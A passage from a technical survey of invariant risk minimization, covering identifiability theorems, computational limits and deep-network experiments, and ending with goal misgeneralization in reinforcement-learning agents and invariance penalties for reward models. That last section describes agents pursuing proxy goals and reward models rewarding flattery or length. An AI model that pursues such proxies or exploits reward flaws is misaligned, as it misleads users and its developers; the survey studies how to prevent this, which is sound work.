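$$Y = X_1 + N_1, \qquad X_2 = Y - 0.9\,X_1 + N_2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.07 overall and −0.54 given $Y$, although $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. The test would accept $X_2$ as a cause, and the resulting predictor could fail when the link from $Y$ to $X_2$ changes. The guarantee that the final predictor has the lowest possible robust error depends on this step, so it needs an assumption that excludes such near cancellations.

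The experiments provide only limited support. Lu and colleagues passed one cause and one effect of the label through a random neural network, trained on two environments, and tested on a third in which the effect was far noisier. Their method had a mean squared error of 28, compared with 150 for IRM and 221 for ERM. But the label equals the cause, which has variance 1, so always predicting zero would have an error of about 1. Plots suggest that the method recovered the hidden features, but it may have failed when inferring them in the test environment, where the effect takes values tens of times larger than in training.

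### From identified invariances to the lowest worst-case error

Even when the training environments reveal every invariance, IRM may choose the wrong invariant predictor. Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that it chooses correctly if the set of possible environments is large enough. They split the input into $X_1$, such as the animal, and $X_2$, such as the background. An environment can have any distribution at all, as long as the distribution of the label given $X_1$ stays fixed. Under squared loss, every solution of the exact IRM problem then has the lowest possible robust error if four conditions hold:

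- The representations that are invariant in training are exactly those that are invariant in every environment.
- The training environments together cover every possible value of $X_1$.
- The representation has at least as many dimensions as $X_1$.
- The probability density of the label given $X_1$ is continuous.

The theorem applies only to continuous representations and classifiers, and it requires the whole distribution of the label given the representation to be invariant, not just its mean.

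One step of the proof shows that $X_2$ can't lower the robust error, because in some environments the background is independent of both the animal and the label, and the best prediction there uses only $X_1$. The other main step shows that a representation which is invariant across all allowed environments must ignore $X_2$. Suppose a representation gives different values to the same animal on grass and on sand. One allowed environment puts this animal on grass exactly when the label falls in some range, and another does so exactly when the label falls outside that range. Given the representation's value for this animal on grass, the probability that the label is in the range is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so the representation isn't invariant.

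In the example from Kamath and colleagues where IRM picks the wrong predictor, the environments differ in only one parameter, so predictors based on either input are invariant. With the larger set of environments here, only predictors based on $X_1$ are invariant.

For classification with binary or multiclass logistic loss, Toyota and Fukumizu replace the continuity condition with the requirement that at least two labels are possible at every value of $X_1$. If the animal determines the label, no allowed environment can pair the same animal with different labels on different backgrounds, and the proof fails. The theorem therefore does not cover noiseless labels. Other results for that case rely on overlapping supports.

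The condition on the training invariances assumes what an identifiability theorem should establish. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge this and describe finding when it holds as an unsolved problem for all invariance methods. Together with the requirement on dimensions, the condition also forces the training environments to cover the entire input space, including backgrounds. If some combinations of animal and background never come close to occurring in training, a continuous representation can equal $X_1$ on all the training data and depend on the background elsewhere. Like the switching predictor, this representation is invariant in training but not in general.

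### Outside the training range

When new environments extend the range of the inputs beyond what training covered, generalizing to them requires strong assumptions about how the input determines the label. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) includes impossibility results that show this.

One sufficient assumption is that the function continues as a straight line beyond the training range. If the training inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the function there is $x^2$, its slope at 1 is 2, so beyond 1 it continues as $2x - 1$, which gives 5 at $x = 3$. If the true function is $x^2$ everywhere, the correct value is 9, and the mistake could not be detected with any amount of data from the training range.

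NILE, the paper's method for such functions, also uses an *instrument*, a variable that affects the label only through the input and is unrelated to any hidden confounder. The instrument helps determine the function inside the training range, and the straight-line assumption determines it outside that range.

### Searching for invariant variables

Few environments can be enough when the inputs are meaningful variables and the learner only has to decide which ones to use. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, study the linear model

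$$Y = \beta^* \cdot X_{S^*} + \varepsilon,$$

where $S^*$ is an unknown set of variables, the coefficients $\beta^*$ are the same in every environment, and the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero given $X_{S^*}$. Other variables may be correlated with the noise. The training environments identify $\beta^*$ if every set that includes variables correlated with the noise, on average over the environments, has different least-squares coefficients in at least two of them. Fan and colleagues describe this condition as minimal for methods that use only linear information.

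Two environments can be enough to identify the invariant features, regardless of the number of variables. In the Gaussian example with spurious means $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, least squares on the two spurious features gives them coefficients of 0.33 and 0.17 in one environment and 0.17 and 0.33 in the other. The coefficients also change for every other set that contains a spurious feature, so two environments identify the invariant feature if the learner observes the features directly. IRM fails on the same distributions because it can choose among infinitely many combinations of the three features, not just their seven nonempty subsets.

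Their estimator, EILLS, adds a penalty to the squared loss:

$$\gamma \sum_{j:\,\beta_j \neq 0}\ \sum_e \Big(\mathbb{E}^e\big[(Y - \beta \cdot X)\,X_j\big]\Big)^2.$$

Unlike IRMv1, EILLS checks the prediction error against each selected variable separately. In the two-bit problem with a shape error rate of 0.1 and a color error rate of 0.2, the average product of the harmful predictor's error with shape is 0.016, and with color it is −0.031. IRMv1 multiplies these averages by the predictor's coefficients, 0.625 and 0.331, and the results cancel when added. EILLS squares the averages before adding them, so they cannot cancel.

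Once the identification condition holds, EILLS needs about as much data as ordinary linear regression, but it is difficult to compute. The guarantee applies only to the global optimum, which Fan and colleagues find by searching through sets of variables. Thirty variables have more than a billion subsets, and 100 have about $10^{30}$.

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proved that no algorithm can avoid this amount of computation in general unless P = NP. The proof uses a simpler problem, in which the learner knows the exact covariances in two environments and only has to decide whether some set of variables has the same nonzero least-squares coefficients in both. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for many problems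 that most computer scientists believe have none. It remains NP-hard even when the environments contain enough information to identify $\beta^*$, so there may be no practical way to extract that information.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in the worst case either. If P ≠ NP, the error of any efficient algorithm can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the data grows. Gu and colleagues contrast this with searching for a small set of predictive variables, where simply penalizing the size of the coefficients usually gives good predictions even if it selects the wrong set. But NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases of selecting variables in a linear model. It doesn't show that typical datasets are hard or directly cover neural networks that learn their own features.

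Their estimator is faster but less general. It penalizes the size of each coefficient, with a larger weight for variables whose inclusion makes the best predictions differ more between environments. If the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure, a strong enough penalty recovers $\beta^*$ with modest computation. A weaker penalty gives a compromise between $\beta^*$ and ERM, which can be useful when the spurious relation is likely to weaken but not reverse. For example, if 95% of cows stand on grass in one training environment and 70% in another, the background still helps in any new environment where more than half do.

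The main identification results compare as follows:

| Assumption | Environments needed | What they identify | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions change continuously with a parameter | No number is enough in general | Nothing beyond the training environments | The relation changes outside the training range |
| Analytic change, finitely many inputs, exact constraint | Almost any two | All invariant predictors | Differences are too small to measure, or new inputs appear |
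| The same, but with only a zero-gradient constraint | A set of positive measure, or $k+1$ for polynomials of degree $k$ in one parameter | All predictors with zero penalty everywhere | Some of these predictors use spurious features |
| Hidden features from an exponential family | $k+1$ combinations of label and environment | The features, up to order and scale | Invariant features vary too little, or the test for causes accepts an effect |
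| Only the label's distribution given $X_1$ is fixed | Enough to reveal all invariances (number unknown) | A predictor with the lowest robust error | Training misses part of the input space |
| Function continues as a straight line | Depends on the instrument | The function outside the training range | The true function curves there |
| Linear model with directly observed variables | Two can be enough | The invariant variables and their coefficients | The search takes too long, or the inputs are mixtures |

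## Whether the theory carries over to deep networks

Most of the theorems so far concern linear models, a few binary features, or predictors constructed for a proof, so they don't directly predict how an invariance penalty will affect a large image or language model.

### The argument from easy cases

A method that fails in the easiest setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one, which is one reason to expect the failures to carry over to deep networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed unlimited data and a perfect optimizer, and IRM still failed in the linear model when there were too few environments. Their assumptions about the data can also be relaxed, since the two classes don't need opposite means and the nonlinear proof works for any distribution concentrated enough around its mean.

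Part of this argument holds for deep networks. In the Gaussian model, the log-odds of the label given the harmful feature $p \cdot z_s$ are the same in every training environment, so a representation that outputs this feature is feasible however flexible the classifier is. Making the representation more flexible adds feasible predictors without removing any, so a deep network that can compute the feature can still use it.

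But this doesn't tell us which feasible predictor training will find. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that the optimal invariant predictor is a stationary point of the IRM objective, where the gradient is zero, but warned that this is misleading because other solutions can be better by the same objective. Training may also miss a harmful predictor even if that predictor has the lowest objective value.

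Real data may also be easier than the models because its spurious features are correlated. Suppose a change in lighting moves the means of a thousand image features along a single line. In the linear model with equal variances, if a combination of features has the same best coefficient at two points on that line, it has the same best coefficient everywhere on it. Two environments would then be enough, instead of a thousand and one. Pretraining could also help by biasing a network toward the invariant features before it is trained on any of the environments.

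### Benchmarks with real images

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM, IRM and seven other methods on seven image datasets. Their test suite, DomainBed, holds out one environment at a time for testing. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 with standard data augmentation on five datasets and used a smaller network for the two based on handwritten digits. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. The average test accuracies were:

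| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment, held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point on average. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it scored 70.2% to ERM's 58.5%. On the other six datasets, ERM averaged 1.8 points higher.

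However, DomainBed is a weak test of the theory. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not how an image determines its label. ERM and IRM then approach the same ideal predictor, so IRM would have little advantage even if it worked perfectly. They also question whether anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to recognize cartoons. IRM rarely helps on such datasets, but the benchmark results don't identify which failure, if any, is responsible.

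Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, give an explanation that doesn't involve invariance. They bound the error in new environments using the predictor's complexity, and conjecture that a method's success depends mostly on how it trades complexity against training error. They recommend using ERM with ordinary regularization and choosing the settings by holding out one training environment at a time. In DomainBed, this selection method lowered ERM's average accuracy by three points, but most of the drop came from Colored MNIST.

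Recent papers still rely on the DomainBed comparison. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites it as motivation for a similar study of models that combine several kinds of input. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists results for PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where ERM reached 85.5% and IRM 83.5%. It reprints these figures from DomainBed's 2021 results, so they aren't new evidence about IRM.

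The choice of pretrained features can matter more than the choice of objective. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained with ERM on features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, averaged 95.0% on PACS. Using information about each image's domain raised this to 96.8%, and the gain was marginal for the largest pretrained models. But CLIP's pretraining data probably included many cartoons and sketches, so these styles weren't new to the model in the way the theorems require.

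Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of invariance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a more direct test on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. The test alters images using a learned model of how they change between domains, then measures how much a network's output changes. Neither the ERM network nor the IRM network was invariant to these alterations. This suggests that IRM didn't achieve its aim, but the test is stricter than the IRM constraint, which compares average labels and doesn't require the same output for every altered image.

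### Planted and natural biases in language

A language task gives a clearer test, because researchers can plant a spurious feature and control its strength. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov studied natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence. They moved from artificial to real data in three steps, each with two training environments.

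In the first step, the premise and the hypothesis were single letters, and the premise implied the hypothesis if the letters matched. The researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels and added a letter that matched the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the test, the labels were correct and the added letter never matched them. ERM got 0% right and IRM got 100%, as the theory predicts.

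For the second step, they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on about 550,000 real sentence pairs. Each hypothesis began with one of three markers, which pointed to the correct label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They compared the results with those of a BERT model trained without markers:

| Share of test markers that are correct | ERM | IRM | Trained without markers |
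|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.5% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| 33% | 85.2% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 0% | 79.2% | 83.5% | 88.9% |

When every marker was misleading, IRM recovered 44% of the accuracy that ERM had lost. ERM did much better than in the toy problem because the sentences were more informative than the markers. A model can reach about 90% accuracy from the sentences alone, compared with 80% from the markers.

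IRM still used the markers, although the environments differed only in how reliable the markers were, so having too few environments is an unlikely explanation. The cause could be the gradient relaxation, memorization or the optimizer, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

The final step used biases that already exist in the datasets. For example, hypotheses that share many words with the premise are often implied by it, and those with negation words often contradict it. Dranker and colleagues built the environments by training a model on only the biased feature and using its predictions to sort the examples by whether the bias favored the right label, a wrong label, or no label. IRM beat ERM when the bias was reversed, but the gain was small and varied widely between random seeds.

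IRM tended to do better than ERM when the bias was strong, most examples contained it, and the training set was large. Otherwise, IRM was less stable and ERM did better. The toy models don't show why the share of examples with the bias matters, because every example in them has the spurious feature. If only a tenth of the examples have it, the feature contributes about a tenth as much to the gradient of the average loss and about a hundredth as much to the squared penalty. The benefit of using the feature falls only to a tenth, so a fixed $\lambda$ discourages its use less.

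### Features that ERM already learns

A network that relies on a spurious feature may still have learned the invariant ones. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, kept the features of a network trained with ERM and retrained only its last layer, using labeled data that included the test environment. This worked about as well as training the whole network with access to the same data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained the last layer on a small set of examples without the spurious correlation. This matched or beat more elaborate methods on standard benchmarks.

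These results suggest that the main problem is often how ERM combines its features rather than which features it learns. They don't show that an invariance penalty could fix the combination, because both experiments used data that an invariance method doesn't have, either data from the test environment or data without the spurious correlation.

They also make the linear theorems more relevant to deep networks. If the features are fixed, choosing the last layer is a linear problem, and the outcome depends on how many feature directions are spurious. The last layer of ResNet-50 receives 2,048 features, so even if only a small fraction of the directions are spurious, they could outnumber the environments in a typical dataset. The exact threshold may differ, since learned features aren't Gaussian.

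### Why IRMv1 shrinks a shortcut but doesn't stop it from forming

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, studied how the weight on a shortcut changes with the strength of the penalty. They used Landau theory, a method from physics that expands a material's energy in powers of its magnetization to explain how the material becomes magnetic. They replaced the energy with the objective and the magnetization with a feature's weight.

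The simplest model has one feature $X$ and predicts $w\theta X$, where $w$ belongs to the representation and $\theta$ to the classifier. Only the product $\beta = w\theta$ affects the prediction. Let $c_e = \mathbb{E}^e[XY]$ and $q_e = \mathbb{E}^e[X^2]$. Half the squared error in environment $e$ is then a constant plus

$$-c_e\beta + \tfrac12 q_e\beta^2.$$

Its derivative with respect to the dummy scale is $q_e\beta^2 - c_e\beta$, so the IRMv1 penalty is

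$$\beta^2(\beta q_e - c_e)^2.$$

When $\beta$ is small, the penalty is about $c_e^2 w^2\theta^2$, which is fourth order in the parameters. The loss contributes $-\bar c\,w\theta$, where $\bar c$ is the average of $c_e$, and weight decay contributes $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(w^2 + \theta^2)$. Both terms are second order, so near zero they outweigh the penalty for any finite $\lambda$. The weight on the shortcut therefore starts to grow whenever $|\bar c| > \mu$, as it would without the penalty, which only limits how large the weight becomes.

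A second-order penalty can stop the growth entirely. One example is $\tfrac12\lambda_2\gamma w^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how much the feature varies between environments. Penalizing differences in a feature's mean has this form. Wang and colleagues compare it with the fourth-order penalty $\tfrac12\lambda_4\gamma\beta^2$ and derive the final weight when both are present:

$$|\beta^*| = \frac{\max\left\{|\bar c| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)},\ 0\right\}}{\bar q + \lambda_4\gamma},$$

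where $\bar q$ is the average of $q_e$. Increasing $\lambda_2$ lowers the numerator until it reaches zero, at $\lambda_2 = (\bar c^2/\mu - \mu)/\gamma$. Increasing $\lambda_4$ only raises the denominator. With $\bar c = 0.5$, $\bar q = 2.25$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, the final weights are:

| Penalty strength | Second-order penalty only | Fourth-order penalty only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
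| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

IRMv1 behaves less smoothly than the pure fourth-order penalty because it also has sixth- and eighth-order terms. Wang and colleagues predict that increasing $\lambda$ can raise the shortcut's weight before the weight suddenly drops. The color bit in the original Colored MNIST problem is an example, with $c_e$ equal to 0.8 and 0.6 and $q_e = 1$. With color as the only feature, $\mu = 0.2$, and the penalty averaged over the two environments, training from near zero gives a final weight of 0.50 without the penalty, 0.55 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.64 at $\lambda = 4$, but only 0.16 at $\lambda = 5$.

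The weight rises at first because the penalty is also small when $\beta$ is close to $c_e/q_e$, the best coefficient in each environment. Weight decay keeps $\beta$ below these values, and the penalty pushes it back up. At $\lambda = 5$ there are two stable weights, 0.16 and 0.64. Training with ERM first and then raising $\lambda$ to 5 moves the weight from 0.50 to 0.64, so the penalty strengthens the shortcut it was meant to remove. A model that also had an invariant feature could behave differently, because it would have another way to lower the loss.

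The leading term of IRMv1 also can't distinguish stable features from unstable ones. Its coefficient is the average of $c_e^2$, which is positive for any predictive feature, even a perfectly stable one. If the loss at $\beta = 0$ is the same in every environment, the corresponding coefficient for the variance penalty is the variance of $c_e$, which is zero only for a stable feature. The variance penalty can therefore distinguish the two near $\beta = 0$.

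### What held in ReLU networks and on MNIST

Wang and colleagues tested the predictions on artificial data with a stable feature, a shortcut and four noise features. They trained on four environments and reversed the shortcut's relation to the label in the test. As predicted, in the model with products of two parameters, mean matching removed the shortcut at a finite strength, the variance penalty shrank it gradually, and IRMv1's path was non-monotonic.

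Sampling noise limited how strong the penalty could be without removing the stable feature. That feature had the same true mean in every environment, but its sample means differed slightly, so mean matching penalized it too. With 256 examples per environment, the stable feature's average measured variation $\gamma$ was 0.029, compared with about 5 for the shortcut. By the formula for the critical strength, mean matching removes the stable feature at about $\lambda = 56$. With 8,192 examples, $\gamma$ falls to 0.0005 and the critical strength rises to about 3,000. Removing the shortcut takes a $\lambda$ of less than 0.6 in both cases, so more data widens the range of strengths that remove only the shortcut.

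The same broad patterns appeared in ReLU networks with one, two and three hidden layers of 32 units. Second-order penalties still removed the shortcut at a finite strength, and fourth-order penalties usually left some of it. But the strengths at which the changes occurred and the behavior under very strong penalties both depended on the network.

The two-parameter formula isn't meant to give exact values for such networks. If a prediction depended on the product of three parameters, for example, the loss would pull the shortcut away from zero only at third order, and weight decay would stop it from growing from zero even without a penalty. Wang and colleagues have a more general theorem for smooth networks, but it applies only near a point where a single direction becomes unstable.

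The MNIST experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 390 units, trained on the digit task from Colored MNIST with the same rate of label flips. A bright corner marker replaced color as the spurious feature, and the marker's correlation with the label was reversed at test time. In one version, all four environments contained the same digit images and label flips, and only the markers differed. In the other, each environment had its own images, matched for similarity.

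The table reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect digit classifier would score about 0.75 on the reversed data because of the flipped labels. Marker response is the average effect of the marker on the output, relative to ERM.

| Digit images in the environments | Method | Marker response | AUC for the true digit class | AUC with the marker reversed |
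|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | ERM | 100% | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Identical | Mean matching | 1.0% | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Identical | Variance penalty | 0.6% | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Different | ERM | 100% | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | Variance penalty | 8.8% | 0.961 | 0.545 |

With identical images, several methods almost eliminated the marker's effect and kept the digit information. IRMv1 damaged it earlier than they did. The variance penalty did as well as mean matching even though its leading term is fourth-order in this setting, so leaving a little of the shortcut's effect isn't always harmful.

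The methods removed the marker's influence less effectively when the environments contained different images. The variance penalty reduced the marker response to 8.8%, but it also shrank the differences between the scores for different digits, so the remaining response could still change the order of the scores. The version with different images is closer to real data, since two hospitals don't have the same set of patients. It also had a quarter as many examples per environment, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the decline came from using different images.

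The tabulated results come from selected points in a scan of penalty strengths. Useful strengths ranged from about a thousand to tens of millions, depending on the method, and the theory doesn't predict which strengths will work for a new network.

With several features, adjusting the penalty's strength is also not enough, because the ideal penalty needs a matrix that describes how each combination of features varies across environments. Wang and colleagues supplied this matrix in one experiment, where two features shifted in opposite directions and their sum was stable. Penalizing each feature separately destroyed the useful sum, while a penalty based on the full matrix kept it and removed a separate shortcut.

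In practice nobody supplies the matrix, and Wang and colleagues point out that finitely many training environments don't determine it without further assumptions. The changes in two features can cancel in every training environment but not in a new one, as in the Gaussian example with spurious means $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$.

### Which failures deep networks have shown

The evidence from deep networks covers some mechanisms much better than others:

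| Failure | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization makes the penalty vanish | Reproduced | The penalty fell towards zero on Colored MNIST while predictions still depended on color |
| IRM doesn't help when stable features determine the label | Reproduced on artificial images | IRM and ERM had similar accuracy on colored digits with clean labels |
| The penalty doesn't match the shift | Reproduced on one image task | The wrong independence constraints had lower accuracy on photographs of toys |
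| Zero-penalty predictors use a spurious feature | Partly reproduced | IRMv1 lost its clear advantage on Colored MNIST with the harmful settings |
| Too few environments | Isolated only in linear models | Simulations with Gaussian features |
| Rules with a large margin on all the training data aren't invariant | Shown only for linear classifiers | Simulations, and Waterbirds with fixed random features |
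| IRM picks the invariant predictor with the worse worst case | Toy models only | The example with three-valued inputs |
| The predictor switches rules outside the training data | Untested | A constructed predictor |

"Partly reproduced" is the hardest status to interpret. Networks trained with the harmful settings from Kamath and colleagues gave mixed results, and nobody has shown that any of the networks reached one of the zero-penalty solutions.

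The linear theory's prediction about the number of environments would be easier to test. Researchers could add several independent spurious features to real images and vary the number of environments while keeping the total number of examples fixed. If the theory carries over to deep networks, accuracy on data with the spurious correlations reversed should improve sharply once the environments outnumber the directions in which the spurious features vary.

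The switching predictor is harder to test, because a network can fail on unfamiliar inputs for many reasons. A convincing experiment would have to show that the network ignores a spurious feature near the training data and uses it farther away, on images where the invariant feature is still clear. The experiments with BERT and ResNet-50 didn't test for this pattern, and both models are small by current standards.

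## What the failures imply for training systems to pursue the intended goal

An image classifier that relies on a spurious feature gives wrong labels, but an agent that relies on one may skillfully pursue the wrong goal. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Shah and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even if the designers specified the reward correctly.

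### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right end of every training level. When they moved the coin elsewhere for testing, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

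More levels of the same kind don't remove the ambiguity. *CoinRun* (2023) describes the same failure in an agent trained on 100,000 levels that differed in layout but always had the coin at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and raising that share helped more. They used ordinary training, with no invariance penalty.

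Greater skill doesn't necessarily help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. If the estimate is biased, a better model of the world helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### Proxies that never separate in training

One can apply the invariance constraint to CoinRun by treating the reward as the label. In the original training levels, reaching the end is always worth 10 points, and so is touching the coin. Both features are invariant no matter how the designers group the levels, so the constraint can't distinguish between them.

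Suppose the designers instead create two groups of levels, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels in one group and 10% in the other. Ignoring coins that the agent touches by accident, reaching the end earns an average of 9.8 points in the first group and 9 in the second. Touching the coin earns 10 in both. The constraint now excludes reaching the end of the level, because the designers varied how often the coin is placed at random.

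Varying one proxy may leave another correlated with the intended goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random, so it couldn't rely on position. They then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The target in training had always been both yellow and a line, so the reward didn't distinguish color from shape. The linear theory has a similar limit, since environments that vary along only one spurious direction don't constrain the others.

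A little variation may not be enough in practice. In another maze, the target was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, the agent generalized better, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

An invariance penalty can't detect a proxy goal that earns the full reward in every training environment. If going to the end of the level is optimal in all of them, no change to the agent's behavior can raise its reward in any of them. This resembles classification with zero training error, but the theorems about classifiers don't transfer directly because they assume fixed examples and labels, while an agent's actions determine which situations it sees next.

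### Searching for levels that separate the goals

Designers can also try to find the informative environments automatically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied training that concentrates on levels where the agent does much worse than it could. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

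where $V$ is the expected return, meaning the total reward with later rewards discounted.

In their analysis of ordinary training, returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can reduce reward, and suppose training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on a fraction $\alpha$ of levels and nothing on the rest, so training may produce this policy if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. If the coin is somewhere other than the end of the level in 1% of training levels, an agent that always goes to the end can be within 0.01 of the best average return and still fail whenever the coin is elsewhere. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

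Minimizing the worst-case regret over all levels avoids the problem. A policy that observes the level can in principle be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best achievable return in each level, and so in any mixture of levels after training. The objective resembles robust error, but regret is measured against the best achievable return, so impossible levels do not dominate the maximum. The guarantee covers only the levels that the training process can generate.

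Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. Agents trained on randomly sampled levels pursued the proxy until the share of levels that separated it from the true goal reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. In the game where the cheese is usually in a corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when that share was 1%. The strongest method edits levels to create similar ones and is given the highest achievable return. It succeeded in every game at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

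Without that knowledge, the same editing method did worse than ordinary training in a game about collecting keys and opening chests. The method estimated regret from the best return the agent had ever achieved in a level. If the agent never finds a good strategy, this estimate understates how much reward it is missing. The methods also can amplify only levels that exist, so when no training level separated the goals, success depended on edits that could create one.

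The approach assumes that designers can train in the informative levels once they find them, and that the reward is correct there. *CoinRun* relaxes the requirement for reward, since its agent kept learning in changed levels without reward information and then pursued the coin. On their own, such levels can reveal that two goals differ but not which one the designers intended, so something else in the method must favor the coin.

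### Invariance penalties for reward models

The theorems apply more directly to a *reward model*, a predictor trained on fixed examples, labeled with human judgments, to score a language model's responses. Developers use these scores as the reward when they train the language model. If people often prefer longer or more flattering answers, the reward model may learn to score length or flattery instead of quality.

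*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) applied an IRM-style penalty to reward functions inferred from expert behavior. The learned rewards led to better policies in changed environments. But the best penalty weight depended strongly on the data and environment, and the method used a linear form of the penalty.

Later methods often start from a named proxy. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) group responses by a suspected factor, such as length, and penalize differences between the groups' score distributions. They note that independence from the factor is necessary but not sufficient for the invariance they want, which is that changing the factor alone leaves the score unchanged.

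Wang and colleagues' test of flattery shows why the form of the penalty matters. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response with a probability of 80% and to the rejected response with a probability of 20%. Consider a perfect reward model that gives 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one. Its average score is 0.8 for responses with the phrase and 0.2 for responses without it, so a penalty that compares all responses together would penalize this model, while one that compares preferred and rejected responses separately would not. The correct comparison depends on how the data arose, as it does for images. They tested both versions and report that their approach reduces several such biases.

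Other work tries to separate the relevant features before scoring. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) isolates hidden variables free of the bias and trains the reward model only on those. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal features to reduce reliance on length and style. Guaranteeing that such methods isolate the relevant variables still requires assumptions that make those variables identifiable.

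### Matched prompts and matched problems

Some variations are easy to produce in text. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They labeled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, because a model that ignored relevant information would be less helpful. They found that standard reinforcement learning improved responses overall but widened the differences in quality between groups.

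Equalizing the average reward across each pair can fail as a remedy if the reward model is biased too. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the reward for every response to a prompt about a man. Identical answers for a man and a woman then have different average rewards, and a penalty on the gap would push the language model to answer the two prompts differently. Reward models learn only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so their training does not prevent this kind of offset between prompts.

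Demir and colleagues therefore score both sets of responses under the same prompt, after changing words such as "he" and "she" to fit, so any constant that the reward model adds for that prompt cancels out. They report that this reduces differences between groups while preserving overall quality. But equal averages don't guarantee equal treatment, because a mix of excellent and poor answers can have the same average reward as consistently mediocre ones.

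Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, used matched problems to train a smaller language model on a larger one's reasoning. The larger model rewrote each problem in four settings (mathematics, medicine, law and science) while keeping its logical structure. For each parameter, the method computes the variance $V$ of the gradient across the four versions and multiplies the average gradient by

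$$e^{-\tau V}, \qquad \tau = 0.5.$$

Parameters on which the versions disagree change less. The model reached 79.4% accuracy on one test of unfamiliar problems, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 73.2% for the best competing method.

The experiment suggests that varied training problems can help a language model of realistic size, but it concerns reasoning, not goals. It also leaves the role of the multiplier uncertain. If two of a problem's four versions have gradients of 0.01 and the other two have gradients of −0.01, the variance is 0.0001 and the multiplier is 0.99995, so the multiplier barely changes the update unless the implementation rescales the gradients. If the larger model writes all four versions in the same distinctive style, that style won't cause disagreement between their gradients.

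### Whether designers can produce the right variation

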